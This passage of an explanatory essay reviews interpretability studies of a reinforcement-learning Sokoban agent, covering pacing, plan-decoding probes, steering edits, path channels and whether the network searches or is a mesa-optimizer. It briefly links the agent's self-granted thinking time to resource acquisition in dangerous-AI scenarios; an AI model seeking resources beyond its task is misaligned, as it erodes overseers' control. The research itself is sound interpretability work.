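Most of the benefit appears within the first 70 million of the 2 billion training steps. On hard levels it then grows a little and levels off, while on medium levels it slowly declines after about 200 million steps. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network gets better at detecting when a medium level needs more time, so forcing it to wait helps less.

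### Pacing before the first push

The trained agent sometimes takes extra time unprompted by walking in a circle or back and forth, touching no box and ending up where it began. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps.

Training could plausibly reinforce pacing, provided that the extra computation helps, even though every step carries a penalty of 0.1 and pacing delays the rewards. In the 40-step example, two steps of pacing at the start lower the return from 2.74 to 2.38. But if the agent has only a 50% chance of solving the level without pacing, and otherwise gets stuck as in the rushed attempt above, the two steps make up for this loss if they raise its chance of success to about 57%.

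The researchers tested this by letting the agent compute without moving. Six of these thinking steps at the start of the level removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. They also waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle of length N and gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more, as long as a typical solution. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier write-up of the project, reported that 82.39% of cycles disappeared when the network was given N thinking steps first.

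The original agent has to move at every step, so in another experiment the researchers trained versions that could also stand still, at a lower penalty than for moving. The lower this penalty was, the more the agents stood still, while the total time spent in cycles, counting standing still, remained roughly constant. This is what we would expect if the cycles mostly served to give the agents extra time. However, the share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60%.

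The last piece of evidence comes from a probe that predicts where the agent will push each box. Taufeeque and colleagues scored its predictions with F1, which reaches 100% only with no misses or false alarms. On hard levels, the score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 at the same point in episodes without a cycle. From this difference, they claim that plans change 60% faster during cycles.

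However, the score at the start of a cycle was only 51%, against 68% in the comparison episodes, which were matched by time but not by plan quality. A worse plan has more room to improve, so the faster rise would be expected if the network paces to improve its plan, but also if it paces on difficult levels for some other reason and the plan improves in the meantime. The replacement experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers supplied the computation themselves and the pacing mostly stopped.

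Filan remarked on AXRP that time to think is a resource, and that stories about dangerous AI often involve systems acquiring resources. Neither he nor Garriga-Alonso knew of an earlier case in which reinforcement learning had taught a network to give itself more time to think. However, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network doesn't represent the fact that it is pacing. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle scored an F1 of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes.

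### Foraging without a level to finish

A Sokoban agent sees the whole board, and its task ends when the last box is in place. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in an agent that just has to stay alive. They modified the survival game Craftax to make ForageWorld, an arena of 96 by 96 squares with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. The agent sees only the 9-by-11 patch around it. Its reward at each step is

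0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

where sign gives 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. An agent with all four levels above 5 earns 0.5 per step, and one that is short only of water earns 0.3. If its health reaches zero, it dies and earns nothing more.

The agent is model-free, with a recurrent network of about 6.5 million parameters and a discount factor of 0.99. In a new arena, it first walks in widening loops around its starting point. Later it returns by direct routes to places where it found food. In 7,978 analysed choices about which place to revisit, five agents favoured places that they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. Agents without a recurrent memory got trapped in small loops and died much sooner.

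Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained linear decoders on the network's activations. The decoders could estimate the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance for times 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. The researchers interpret this as evidence of a capacity for long-range memory and planning.

That interpretation needs a large qualification, because the network was also trained on a second task, reporting its current position. When the researchers removed this task, the decoders fell to chance. In effect, the researchers had trained the network to form the representation they later decoded, although the task covered only the current position, not future ones. Agents trained without the second task moved around in much the same way but did worse in large arenas.

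Predicting a position 50 steps ahead does not require the agent to have chosen a route either. An agent's present position already carries a good deal of information about where it will be soon, especially if it often returns to the middle of the arena, as these agents did. The researchers partly addressed this problem by comparing their decoders with a baseline built from the agent's average movement. They did not test whether writing a different destination into a trained network would make the agent walk there.

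### Planning or good heuristics?

Guez and colleagues defended judging planning by its effects. Suppose someone trains a network to imitate a planner almost perfectly. If we only want to know how well the network will play, perhaps we should count it as planning, however it works inside. But a researcher who hopes to read an agent's plan or replace its goal needs to know whether the agent contains a plan or a goal, and a good imitation might contain neither.

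Their behavioural tests are also easier to pass than they seem, because dead-end filling can pass them without ever comparing the outcomes of different routes. The maze network trained on 9-by-9 mazes and could fill dead ends in a 33-by-33 one, so it handles unfamiliar situations. It also benefits from extra time. If we stop the algorithm after two rounds in the small maze above, part of a false trail is still open.

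Even the agent's pacing could come from a simple rule that doesn't involve predicting what happens after a push. For example, a network might wander until some activation at a box's square is strong enough, and only then push the box. The activation would build up more slowly on a difficult level, so the agent would wander for longer. Thinking steps would let the activation build up without the wandering.

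Bush and colleagues raise the same doubt about the DRC, whose apparent planning might come from complex learned heuristics. To test this, they trained probes to look for a plan in its activations, then edited those activations to see whether the agent would follow a different plan.

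## Does the Sokoban network store a plan that drives its actions?

For these tests, Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC. It has the same design as the network that Taufeeque's group trained, but it trained for 250 million steps instead of 2 billion, and its input gives each square as one of seven symbols, such as wall, floor or box, instead of a coloured pixel. The network makes three passes through its layers before each move, and Bush's group calls each pass a tick. It solves 97.3% of new levels of the kind it trained on.

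### A plan as arrows on a map

Before they could train a probe, the researchers had to guess what form a plan might take. What happens on a Sokoban square depends only on the squares around it, and the DRC keeps separate activations for every square. They therefore guessed that the network stores its plan square by square, like arrows drawn on a map, and looked for two kinds of arrow:

- *Agent approach direction*: whether the agent will step onto this square again and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive.
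- *Box push direction*: whether the agent will push a box off this square and, if so, in which direction the next one will go.

For each concept, every square gets one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let each episode finish and then labelled every square at every step. For example, if the agent pushes one box off a square to the right at step 12 and another off it upwards at step 30, the square's box label is "right" until step 12, "up" from then until step 30, and "never" after that.

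The smallest probes read the 32 activations that one layer's memory holds at a single square. They compute a weighted sum for each of five labels and output the label with the highest sum, which takes 32 × 5 = 160 weights. Such a probe has information about the rest of the board only if the network has already brought it to that square. If the probe correctly predicts that a box will leave the square upwards twenty moves later, the network must have already computed most of that prediction. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw input, which contains only what currently stands on each square.

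Accuracy would be a misleading score here. On most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would usually be correct. F1 avoids the problem by combining precision, which for "up" is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true "up" squares that the probe finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For boxes leaving upwards, the layer 2 probe has a precision of 0.905 and a recall of 0.920, which gives an F1 of 0.913. Macro F1 is the plain average over the five labels. A probe that always answers "never" can't score more than 0.2, because it gets zero for each of the four directions. Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues list for each label gives the following:

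| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw input, 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 2, 3×3 patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Adding the neighbouring squares doubles the baseline's score but hardly helps a probe on layer 2. This suggests that the network stores each arrow at the square it belongs to.

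The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained much larger probes, with 10,240 weights, to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead from a layer's activations for the whole board. These probes did only a little better than probes trained on the raw input, so the network probably doesn't hold such a list, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read. A map of arrows leaves out some information that a list would include. For instance, if two planned routes start near the agent, the arrows alone usually don't show which it will follow first.

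When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board, most joined into paths from boxes to targets. The maps often had mistakes, such as a missing arrow, with far more in the agent's walking routes than in the box routes. They suspect that the network mainly plans where the boxes will go and adds the walking where needed. In some handmade levels they removed the agent from the board, and the network still formed routes for the boxes.

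### What happens to the plan during thinking steps

In 1,000 episodes, the researchers made the agent wait for five thinking steps before its first move, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. They decoded the plan after each tick and compared it with what the agent later did. The match improved over the 15 ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same improvement in their own network, where the chains of arrows leading from the boxes also grew longer.

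*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a plain-language summary of the Bush project, uses this result to argue against the simpler explanation that the agent just recalls moves that worked before, since recalled moves would not necessarily get more accurate with time. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but F1 measures how well the arrows match the agent's later behaviour, not how good that behaviour is, so a bad plan would score perfectly if the agent stuck to it.

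Results on a set of handmade levels connect the plan's content more closely to success. Each level has a corridor with one target at its entrance and a box and a second target at its far end. The agent starts beside another box, which it can push straight onto the entrance target. This earns a reward but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps when the corridor had length 2, but it needed two thinking steps to do so at length 10 and three at length 14.

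Bush and colleagues illustrate five of the longest levels, all of which the agent fails without thinking steps. At first the decoded plan has the agent walking straight into the nearby box. As the ticks pass, a line of arrows grows back from the far end of the corridor. When the line reaches the entrance, the plan changes, and the agent pushes the box out of the way instead.

To see when the arrows appear in training, they also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes on each copy, because the agent's behaviour, and so the correct labels, had changed. They then counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy could solve only when given five thinking steps. Copies with more readable arrows gained more from the extra time. This is weak evidence by itself, because most things about a network improve early in training. A more specific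 measure, how much the plan improved between the first tick and the fifteenth, also rose and fell with the number of extra levels solved.

### Rewriting the arrows

To test whether the agent acts on the plan that the probes decode, Bush and colleagues used the probes' weights as steering vectors. Adding the weights for one label to the activations at a square raises the probe's score for that label. If the network decodes its plan in the same way, this should also add a new direction to the plan at that square.

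The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and made eight versions of each by rotating and reflecting it, for 200 in all. Without intervention, the agent takes the short path. At every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to every square of that path. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long path until the agent stepped there. In another 200 levels, the agent could push one box along a short path or a long one, and they made the same edits with the box vectors. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level using the long path. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with vectors of similar length from probes with random weights.

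| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well. Each figure is an average over five probes, and for the agent routes the standard deviation was between 33 and 38 percentage points, so some random vectors must have worked often and others hardly ever. The random vectors may have succeeded because the levels offer only two routes, so almost anything that disturbs the short one could send the agent down the other. The trained vectors still did far better in most cases, but for box routes in layer 1 the advantage was only about 25 points.

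The result of a further experiment is harder to explain as a disturbance, because the intervention made the agent better at the game. The researchers built 200 more levels with a corridor that the agent can block. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps and most with a few. The researchers then drew a single arrow on the map, either for the agent to enter the corridor or for the nearby box to move aside. With the right arrow in the right layer, the agent solved levels it otherwise failed, without any thinking steps. In layer 2, the agent's arrow was very effective, while the box's arrow did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box's arrow was more effective than the agent's.

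### Box routes on difficult levels

In all these levels the agent faces one clear choice, and the researchers knew both options in advance. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to know whether the result held on standard difficult levels, which an agent can't solve by greedily taking the nearest reward. They used probes that read one square at a time, like the small probes above, but combine all three layers. They left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming then.

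The box probe reached an F1 of 86.4% and the agent probe 72.3%. These scores pool the labels instead of averaging over them, so they aren't directly comparable with the macro F1 scores above. The box probe also predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. That figure counts only moves that happened, so wrong extra predictions don't lower it as they do the F1. Even so, 50 steps is a long way ahead for a network whose typical training level takes 30 steps, and at its discount factor a reward that far off keeps only about 22% of its value.

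To edit the plan, they used a more careful method than adding the same vector every time. Let *h* be the activations, *p* the probe's weights for the label they want, and h·p the probe's score for that label. They choose a target score α and compute

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *p*. This is the smallest change to *h* that brings the score up to α.

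Suppose there are two activations, h = (−1, 2), and the probe's weights are p = (3, 4). The score is −3 + 8 = 5, and ‖p‖² is 9 + 16 = 25. If α is 30, the score is 25 too low, so the formula adds 25/25 = 1 copy of *p*. The new activations are (2, 6), and their score is 6 + 24 = 30.

In this example, simply adding *p*, as Bush and colleagues did, gives the same result. With other starting scores the methods differ:

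| Score before | Copies of *p* that the formula adds | Score after | Score after adding *p* once |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45 | 3 | 30 | −20 |
| 5 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 30 | 45 |
| 35 | 0 | 35 | 60 |

A fixed addition can thus be too weak where the network strongly favours another direction and needlessly strong elsewhere. Both groups found that overly strong edits damage the agent's play. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other four labels to zero. They report that they needed this method to see any causal effects on the hard levels.

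The causal effect is the share of cases in which an edit changes the agent's action as intended. The average column below is based on 24,000 cases. The last two rows are for probes that predict which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill next.

| Probe | F1 | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
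| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Many of the edits call for a move that ruins the level, such as pushing a box against a wall when its target is elsewhere, and the box edits seemed to fail mostly in these cases. The best-case column therefore covers all three alternative directions for a box and counts a success if at least one of them worked without leaving the box obviously stuck.

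But three attempts would raise the success rate anyway. If each attempt independently worked 49.3% of the time, at least one would work 87% of the time, more than the observed 82.5%. So the best-case figure alone doesn't show that the network was rejecting bad pushes.

The edits also tend not to last. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one and followed that. In a nearly empty level, for example, the agent followed the box arrows for four steps while the researchers kept editing them, then switched to a shorter route. The edits evidently didn't remove whatever makes the network favour finishing the level quickly.

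### Why the studies differ on agent moves

For boxes, the two studies broadly agree that the arrows drive behaviour. For the agent's own moves, one reports success rates of up to 98.8% and the other an average effect of 7.1%. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this gap.

The levels are probably the most important difference. When a short path and a long path lead to the same boxes, the box routes don't determine which path the agent should take. On a hard level, the next push usually determines where the agent has to walk. Taufeeque and colleagues saw signs of this in levels they made by hand. In one, the agent could reach a single box by two equally good paths. Without intervention, it took three steps to the right, came back and went left. When the researchers drew agent arrows along either path at the first step, the agent followed that path. Where many routes were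 possible, the agent arrows had less influence and the box arrows guided the agent better. They concluded that the network relies on box directions where it can and treats agent directions as secondary, which fits what Bush and colleagues suspected from the mistakes in the decoded maps.

The edits also covered different amounts of the board. Bush and colleagues marked the whole short path as "never" and renewed the marks at every step. On the hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square and left the arrows on all the others. They think this may have given the network contradictory information. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" marks, their success rate fell much more for agent routes than for box routes. They suggest that the network chooses walking paths largely by avoiding squares it has marked as "never". If so, editing only the agent's current square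 should do little, even in their network.

The two groups' probes may also have been trained to detect slightly different things. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their agent label as the direction in which the agent will leave a square. Bush and colleagues used the direction of arrival, and found that single-square probes decoded it moderately better than the direction of leaving.

Finally, the percentages measure different things. The 98.8% is the share of levels in which the agent took the one alternative that the researchers had built for it, and random vectors produced the same result in about 30% of cases. The 7.1% is the share of single edits that changed the action as intended, and many of those edits were meant to produce a pointless step. Running each group's method on the other group's levels could separate these explanations.

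The two papers' matching findings about boxes aren't fully independent, since Garriga-Alonso is an author of both and Taufeeque and colleagues adapted some of their probes from Bush and colleagues. But each group trained its own network and tested it on different levels.

Box routes are also only part of a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the agent must know the order in which to move the boxes and how to walk from one to the next. Their probe for the next box predicts well but has a causal effect of only 5.5%. So there is good evidence that the network's activations causally represent the box routes, but little evidence that they causally represent the order of the boxes.

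### Playing larger levels through the probes

Taufeeque and colleagues then used probes to replace part of the network. The convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the final block of 256 units only works on ten-by-ten boards (including the outer wall), because it has a separate weight for each activation. Based on its published dimensions, the network has about 820,000 of its 1.29 million parameters in this block.

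The researchers removed the block and put four probes in its place, one for each move. Each probe reads the last layer and outputs, at every square, a score for whether its move comes next. To turn these scores into one decision, they take the average score over the board, the highest score and the share of squares with a positive score. They then combine the three with fitted weights and add a constant for each move. For "up", this gives

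1.21 × average − 0.06 × highest + 0.21 × share + 0.33

and the agent makes the move with the highest total. They fitted these few numbers on 3,000 levels to imitate the original block. The convolutional layers received no further training.

The modified network was tested on levels from a public website, many of them larger than its training levels and with more than four boxes. It solved 221 of the 486 levels within the original size, 38 of the 203 that were more than ten squares in only one direction, and 64 of the 484 that were more than ten squares in both. Across the site's collections, the largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels. It did best on collections that people also find easy, including one made for children, and solved nothing in several of the harder ones. One large level needed 128 thinking steps.

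The modified network failed most of the larger levels, so it is far from a general Sokoban solver. But the result helps locate the plan, because four linear probes and a few fitted numbers could hardly have replaced the final block if that block had been doing most of the planning. The convolutional layers must already contain most of what the agent needs to choose its next move, even on board sizes that were not in the training data.

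The researchers also looked for where this breaks down. They built levels with a simple but long solution: the agent has to push boxes from one side to the other through a zigzag of vertical lanes. The network solved every such level up to 15 by 15 squares and none that were 16 by 16 or larger. On the larger boards it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route, however many thinking steps it had.

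## How does the Sokoban network build a plan and turn it into a move?

Probes can locate a plan without explaining how the network builds it or why the plan runs out on the larger zigzag boards. Taufeeque, Tucker, Gleave and Garriga-Alonso, who had all worked on the 2024 study, examined the same network's individual channels and the weights between them. They published their results in June 2025 as *Interpreting learned search* and presented a revised version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The new title reflects a more cautious view of their findings.

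Several popular tools didn't work well on this network. The researchers tried pruning it, running an automated search for the connections responsible for its behaviour, and training sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split activations into simpler features. They made more progress by looking at the channels one at a time.

### A channel for each direction

Each of the network's three layers outputs 32 channels, for 96 in total. The researchers viewed every channel as an image while the network played, and could interpret many of them without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, activation is high on squares from which a box will later move right. They call the channels that represent future moves "path channels".

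Reading the channels takes some care. Many are out of line with the board by a square or two, so the activation for one square appears on a neighbouring one. Some also use strongly negative values where others use positive ones. The researchers estimated each channel's shift and corrected for it before sorting the channels into groups:

| Group | What the activation marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
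| Box movement | The direction in which a box will leave a square | 20 |
| Agent movement | The direction in which the agent will leave a square | 10 |
| Combined path | Moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The agent's next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The agent's next move, on every square | 4 |
| Entity | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
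| No label | Unknown | 21 |

The box, agent and combined groups make up the 59 path channels. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information or have no known meaning.

Because the researchers assigned these labels by hand, they checked them with a regression. It predicted each channel's activations from five features of the current picture, such as empty targets, and twelve features of the agent's future behaviour, such as whether a box will leave a square upwards. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations. This fell to 21% when the regression used only the current picture, so these channels seem to contain information about future moves.

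The labels are less clear-cut for some other groups. The combined path channels reached a correlation of 48% and the unlabelled channels 40%, so classifying a channel as a path channel or as unexplained is partly a matter of judgement.

### How a route grows

The weights connecting one channel to another form a kernel, a small grid of numbers that determines how an activation on one square affects the squares around it. If the box-right channel stores rightward pushes, its kernels should show how the network computes where those pushes go.

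A route begins in the encoder, the two layers that process the picture of the level. These layers only multiply and add, so the researchers could combine their weights with those of the next layer into a single 9-by-9 kernel for each channel. The box-right kernel raises the activation on a few squares to the right of a box or the agent. It also raises it on a few squares to the left of a target, because a box pushed right onto the target must come from there. The network thus starts with short fragments at both ends of a possible route.

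Other kernels, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen the fragments. If box-right is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right, and a backward kernel activates it on the square to the left. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, for example from box-right to box-down. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight and to turn only when it is blocked.

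These descriptions come from averages over many kernels. The researchers also show individual kernels between box-down channels. Many match the ideal pattern, but most do not, often because the pattern is shifted or includes an extra square or two.

The extension kernels alone would extend a route too far, for example past its target or into a wall. The encoder and the channels that mark fixed features of the level prevent this by contributing negative values. In one example, the kernels extend a box-right route onto the squares of the box and the target, and these negative values cancel the extension there.

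Each kernel moves activation by only one square, but the network can apply several in a row before each move because every layer has path channels. On a 20-by-20 board, the fragments grew by seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. Taufeeque and colleagues had also trained a smaller DRC with one layer and one pass per move. Their box probe predicted its distant moves less well than those of the full network, as we would expect if its routes grow more slowly. (The smaller network is also a weaker player in general, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.)

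The extension mechanism also suggests why the network fails on large zigzag boards. On a 40-by-40 board, the activations faded along the route until the plan stopped growing after about 10 to 15 squares. As a simplified example, suppose each square passes on 80% of its activation to the next. After ten squares, only 11% is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, which leaves 66% after ten squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activation grows with distance.

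The researchers tried the same change on the real network. When they multiplied the kernels that update its hidden state by 1.2, it could solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 before, and a different 40-by-40 level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere changed chaotically. These results are from the 2025 version of the paper. The conference version gives 1.4 as the factor that solved a 40-by-40 level, so the best setting is unclear.

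This is good evidence that fading activations cause the failures. It is weaker evidence for the exact role of the path channels, because the researchers scaled all the hidden-state kernels together. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well.

### A dead end at a fork

The network also needs a way to abandon a bad route. The small level below shows how it does this. A is the agent, B the box, F a fork, D a dead end and T the target.

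```
# # # # # # #
# . . . . . #
# A B . F D #
# # # # . # #
# # # # T # #
# # # # # # #
```

The solution is to push the box right to F, walk around through the top row and push it down to T. If the agent pushes the box on to D, the box is stuck there permanently.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the rules are much simpler than the network's. A step straight ahead passes on 0.8 of an activation, and a turn passes on 0.5. When two directions compete on a square, each loses half of the other's value if that value is positive. A wall adds −2 to any push into it. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out the fragment that grows backwards from the target, and it holds the values before the fork fixed.

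The encoder gives "right" a value of 1 at the box. The extension kernel passes on 0.8 to the next square, and from there "right" reaches the fork with 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The turn kernel gives "down" at the fork 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The values then change as follows:

| Stage | "Right" at F | "Down" at F | "Right" at D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route reaches the fork | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The two directions compete | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0 |
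| The route extends to D and meets the wall | 0.44 | 0.08 | −1.65 |
| The negative value travels back to F | −0.88 | 0.40 | −1.65 |

In the second row, "right" becomes 0.64 − 0.20 = 0.44 and "down" becomes 0.40 − 0.32 = 0.08. "Right" is stronger, so it then extends to D, where the wall lowers its value to 0.8 × 0.44 − 2 = −1.65. The backward kernel carries 0.8 of this value to the fork, where competition from "down" subtracts another 0.20, so "right" becomes 0.64 − 1.32 − 0.20 = −0.88. Because "right" is now negative, it no longer reduces "down", which returns to 0.40, and the route can continue towards the target.

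When a route is blocked, the kernels that extend good routes also carry a signal of the blockage back along it, so the network needs no separate mechanism for backtracking.

The researchers traced a real case of this on a 20-by-20 level, where the route was growing backwards from the target. At a junction it went straight on, because the straight kernels are stronger, then hit one wall, turned and hit another. The activation at the second wall became strongly negative and spread back along the route. This weakened the original direction at the junction, so the route took the other branch and joined the fragment coming from the box.

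To test whether the negative values caused this, the researchers made the activations on the wall squares positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. In the invented example, the same edit would change −1.65 at D to 1.65, and "right" would stay ahead at the fork.

The researchers repeated the test on 512 levels, looking for cases where the activation for a planned move fell by more than half in one step after the activation at a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in long-term path channels, which hold more distant moves, but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers think that negative values in the short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as suppressing rival directions and avoiding pushes that ruin the level, and they did not filter out those cases. The experiment supports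 the mechanism, but it measures activations, not how many levels the network solves because of backtracking.

To test how directions compete, a process they call winner-takes-all, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one starting with a push down and the other with a push to the right. Both had similar activations at first, but one was slightly stronger and suppressed the other within about two steps. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is a direct causal test, but it used only one specially built level.

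### Two boxes on the same square

Competition creates a problem when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. Suppose one box will cross it to the right two moves from now and another will cross it downwards twenty moves after that. The network has to store both pushes, but "right" would suppress "down".

The Sokoban network uses separate channels for near and distant moves. Short-term channels are good at predicting moves up to about 10 steps ahead, while long-term channels are better at predicting later moves, up to the end of the episode. Only the short-term channels suppress each other, so a plan can remain in a long-term channel without interference.

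In the example, the long-term box-down channel would be active on the square from early on. Its signal could not yet enter the short-term box-down channel, because the short-term box-right channel closes a gate on the way in. Once the first box had crossed, the "right" activation would disappear, the gate would open, and the push down would become a short-term plan.

The researchers measured this sequence by averaging over squares where a push in one direction was followed by a push in another. For every direction except up, the long-term activation fell after the first push, as the explanation predicts.

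Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are labeled long-term, compared with only one of the ten agent-movement channels. This fits the earlier evidence that the network plans box routes far ahead and works out much of the agent's walking later.

To find out how much the network relies on remembered plans, the researchers removed the memory of selected channels. They set each channel's previous value to zero and recomputed its activation from the previous picture alone. The channel could still hold whatever the network can work out in a single step, but nothing it had built up over several. They ran the test on medium levels, of which the intact network solves 76.6%. The last column applies the reported drops to that figure:

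| Channels that lose their memory | Drop in solve rate | Levels still solved, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | 32% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% | 45% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% | 69% |

The random sample matters because cutting 59 channels would probably do more damage than cutting 37, whatever they contained. When equal numbers were cut, removing path channels still did about four times as much damage. The 21 unlabelled channels are all among the other 37, so they probably don't hold much of the long-term plan. They could still be important within a single step, because this test leaves the computation within each step intact.

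The network can also solve about a third of the medium levels without any path memory, apparently by rebuilding enough of the plan at every step.

The network seems to store its plan mainly in the hidden state, the channels that each ConvLSTM layer passes on, rather than in the cell state, the layer's separate internal memory. When the researchers replaced the hidden-state channels with their averages at the start of each step, the network solved no levels. Doing the same to the cell state reduced the solve rate by only 21%.

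### From a route to a move

To turn a box's route into a move for the agent, the network first copies the route into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square. For example, the agent has to stand above a box to push it down, so the agent-down channel contains the box-down route moved up by one square. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which also find a path from the agent to the box.

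The four grid-next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square. Some of their inputs subtract box routes from agent routes. Others respond to the agent's position or suppress the channels for competing moves. As a result, one of the four channels activates strongly at the agent's square.

Finally, the network takes the highest value in each of these channels and copies it to every square of a matching pooled-next-action channel. The last block of the network reads the pooled channels and outputs the move. This helps explain why a few simple probes could replace that block on larger boards.

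After the agent moves, the network receives a new picture. The encoder responds to the new positions of the agent and the box by adding opposite-sign values to the path channels. This removes the completed move and leaves the rest of the route in place.

The researchers tested the labels by editing the channels to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take. They collected 10,000 moves and counted an edit as successful if they could produce any of the alternatives they were aiming for:

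| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action | 99.7% |
| Grid next action | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Earlier box probe | 82.5% |
| Earlier agent probe | 20.7% |

The results above 98% confirm how the network reads out its next move, but they reveal little about planning because the channels involved come just before the output, so changing them is almost the same as changing the move itself. The score for the box-movement channels is more informative, since those channels hold routes that may be many moves long.

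The score for editing the box channels is only slightly better than the earlier box probe's best-case score, and the margins of error overlap. The comparison also isn't exact, because the probe scores come from hard levels and the later study used medium levels by default. For boxes, reading the channels directly simplifies the explanation without clearly making the edits more effective. The improvement for agent moves is much larger. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to moments when the agent is pushing a box, because the agent-movement channels don't control its next step then.

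### Is this search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, meaning it does not choose between several plans by their predicted outcomes. A probe for the value of each plan failed. They saw the network replace one plan with another, but found no evidence that it held two at once. The comparison with A\* did not suggest search either.

The 2025 text came close to the opposite conclusion. It listed four parts of a search algorithm:

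- a representation of states
- a transition model, which predicts where each action leads
- a heuristic for deciding what to explore next
- a value function for choosing between plans

It matched each of these to something in the network. The extension kernels were the transition model, because they encode how a push changes a box's position. The path-channel activations represented the plan, and their strength acted like a value function. Blocked routes lost activation, and the network selected the route with the strongest activation.

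The conference version makes more cautious claims. The abstract of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes the kernels as "part of a learned transition model" and the algorithm as "planning-like", and makes no claim about a value function. The main text compares the activations to a Q-function, which estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given situation, but also notes differences. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use the weaker phrase "sort of a value function". They still call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", and the conference paper keeps that claim too.

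It seems right to be cautious about calling the activations estimates of value. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, each two squares short of the target. The network chose a 13-step route over a 7-step one because the longer route reached the target with a stronger activation. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. The activations therefore depend on how the network builds a route and how soon the route reaches the target, so they are a poor guide to the reward it will bring.

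The 2024 conclusion needs one correction. The winner-takes-all experiment shows that the network can hold two rival routes at once and then choose one, so it meets two of the three conditions in the 2024 definition. It only partly meets the third, which is evaluating outcomes. The network rejects routes that run into walls, which is a simple kind of evaluation, but there is no good evidence that it compares the outcomes of two workable routes.

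This might also explain why the value probe failed. If the network uses the same activations to represent routes and to evaluate them, there may be no separate value for a probe to find. That is a guess, since the probe could have failed for other reasons.

I would call this a limited form of search over routes for individual boxes.

The Sokoban network builds a plan from both ends of a route, drops branches that fail, and briefly keeps more than one option open. It is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense only if it also explicitly represents the objective it is searching for.

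### What the explanation leaves out

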